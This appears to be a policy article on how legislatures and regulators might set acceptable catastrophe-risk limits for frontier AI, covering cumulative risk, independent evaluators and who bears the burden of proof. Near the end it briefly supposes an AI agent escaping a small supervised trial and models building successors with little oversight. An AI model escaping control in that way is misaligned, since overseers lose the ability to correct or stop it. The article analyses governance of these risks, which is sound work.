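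Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with their own limits but think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to set them. Setting a limit requires weighing harms against benefits, deciding how much developers should pay for safeguards, and allowing for uncertainty. These are political judgements, so a legislature should probably set or approve the limit after consulting the public, and a regulator should turn it into technical requirements. No major jurisdiction has yet set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026).

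The limit has to cover the whole industry, because risks accumulate. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's view that a 2% chance of extinction would be worth accepting to continue AI development. If every new model carried a 2% risk, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 releases. Suppose a legislature instead allowed a total risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, and five developers each released four models. Each release could then carry a risk of about 1 in 200,000. A sixth developer would need part of that allowance, so dividing it could protect incumbents, as von Thun fears.

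Some developers compare a new model's risk with that of their previous model or a competitor's. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed. If each model may be 10% riskier than the last, the tenth successor can be about 2.6 times as risky as the original.

An independent body would also have to check developers' claims. Google has proposed one that industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise, with independent and industry representatives on its board. According to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, this body would set standards, oversee audits before release and pay enough to attract specialists. CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* proposes that industry pay for shared testing tools but that institutions with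 a record of serving the public interest carry out the evaluations. It cautions that no institution has yet tested frontier models at scale. Industry funding would not necessarily make such a body useless, since drug companies help fund the FDA. But the 737 MAX suggests that letting developers choose their evaluators or classify their own failures would be unwise.

The hardest problem is that nobody can reliably measure the risk of an AI catastrophe, partly because tests of ordinary size can miss rare failures. A developer also has a reason to estimate the risk as low if a high estimate would stop it from releasing a model. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using a risk limit mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are easier to test. Ziosi and colleagues point out that such thresholds mostly show that a harm is possible, and often leave out outside conditions that affect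 how likely it is.

Expert judgement can fill some of the gap. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years above 10% for five of 24 risks, and above 5% for all 24, even if companies and governments adopted cost-effective safeguards. Many risk-management frameworks would treat 10% as intolerable. But these estimates are opinions about unprecedented events, and the study acknowledges that biases may have inflated them.

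When the evidence can't show whether a model is below the limit, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. Häggström would require developers to show before release that the risk is small. With a very low limit, that could stop frontier development. If regulators instead had to prove that a model exceeded the limit, they could rarely act before it caused harm.

The burden of proof could depend on whether a mistake is reversible. A developer might need only modest evidence of safety to offer a model to a small group of vetted users through a service it can switch off. It would need much stronger evidence to publish the weights, or to let a model build its successor with little supervision. A regulator would still have to judge borderline cases, and even a small trial could go wrong if an agent escaped. But the law has to assign the burden to someone. If it sets only a numerical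 threshold, developers will decide what to do when the tests are inconclusive, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra.
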